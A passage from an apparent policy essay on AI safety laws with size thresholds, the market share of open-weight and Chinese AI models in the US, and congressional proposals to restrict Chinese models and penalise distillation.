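AI safety laws with size thresholds should do much less of this damage. GDPR's main duties apply to a hobbyist with one app as well as to Google, and many app developers earned too little to justify the work of complying. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a language model has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The app study is therefore a poor guide to what these laws will do, though it is a good argument against safety laws without thresholds.

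The study of suppliers is more relevant. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because the websites could be liable for what a supplier did. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might reason similarly and prefer a large developer with an audited safety plan, even if the law exempted the smaller one. Exempt developers could reduce this problem by volunteering for an audit, but they would then have to pay for an audit the law didn't require.

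### Open-weight models are gaining customers

So far, safety rules have not kept open-weight models out of the American market. In August 2026, 60% of the text that Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

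OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Its customers want to switch between models, so they probably care more about price than most customers do, and models that account for a large share of the text can earn a small share of the revenue. However, the House chairs note that OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run open models on their own machines.

Companies also choose open models for reasons besides price. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", while open ones could be adapted freely. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Open-source advocates fear losing this kind of opportunity.

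The best open models are also close to the best closed ones. According to Hot Air, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. However, GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's best public model, and a single index can overstate how good a model is. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That is consistent with earlier estimates of the gap between open and closed models.

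If large American companies have been trying to use safety talk to suppress open models, they have had little success. But most of the successful open developers are Chinese laboratories that American safety laws barely reach. The House chairs found that the United States lacks open models with competitive price and performance. Safety laws probably did not cause this, because SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and Meta's largest open Llama models were below its threshold. More likely, the leading American companies prefer to sell access to their best models.

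### Limits on Chinese models are a separate issue

The chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. Its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and stopping cities and states from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

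The chairs' proposals depend on where a model comes from, whereas a safety rule like SB 53's depends on how a model was made and how dangerous it could be, and applies to American and Chinese developers alike. Under the proposals, a federal contractor couldn't use a Chinese model even if it showed no dangerous abilities in any test, but could use an American model with identical abilities. The chairs worry that the United States will come to depend on technology under Beijing's influence, and that Chinese models may have hidden flaws. Uren finds them "a bit handwavy" about the flaws, and notes that DoorDash, one of the companies they questioned, already treats everything these models produce as untrusted.

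Limits like these could cost some small companies far more than SB 53 does. A start-up that pays $5,000 a month for a Chinese model through an online service could pay up to $150,000 for the same amount of text from the most expensive American one. The recommendations would require it to switch models for work on a federal contract, but wouldn't affect it if it sold only to consumers. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told CNBC that action against Chinese models could harm start-ups that rely on them. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings warned that a complete ban might violate the constitutional right to free speech, because anyone can download the models.

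American companies with closed models would gain customers from such limits, whatever the motive. The critic Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares the case for restricting Chinese AI to the campaign against TikTok, which also relied on national security arguments. The motives are similarly mixed for a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that could lead to sanctions on Chinese companies for copying American models through distillation. Huizenga calls the practice economic coercion and theft. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fear imitations that are both less safe and cheaper.

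But the chairs also recommend a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If Congress paid for this before it restricted the Chinese models, start-ups could switch to an American open model instead of a closed one. With the restrictions alone, many would have to buy from the companies that Sacks and Ng accuse of wanting a cartel.
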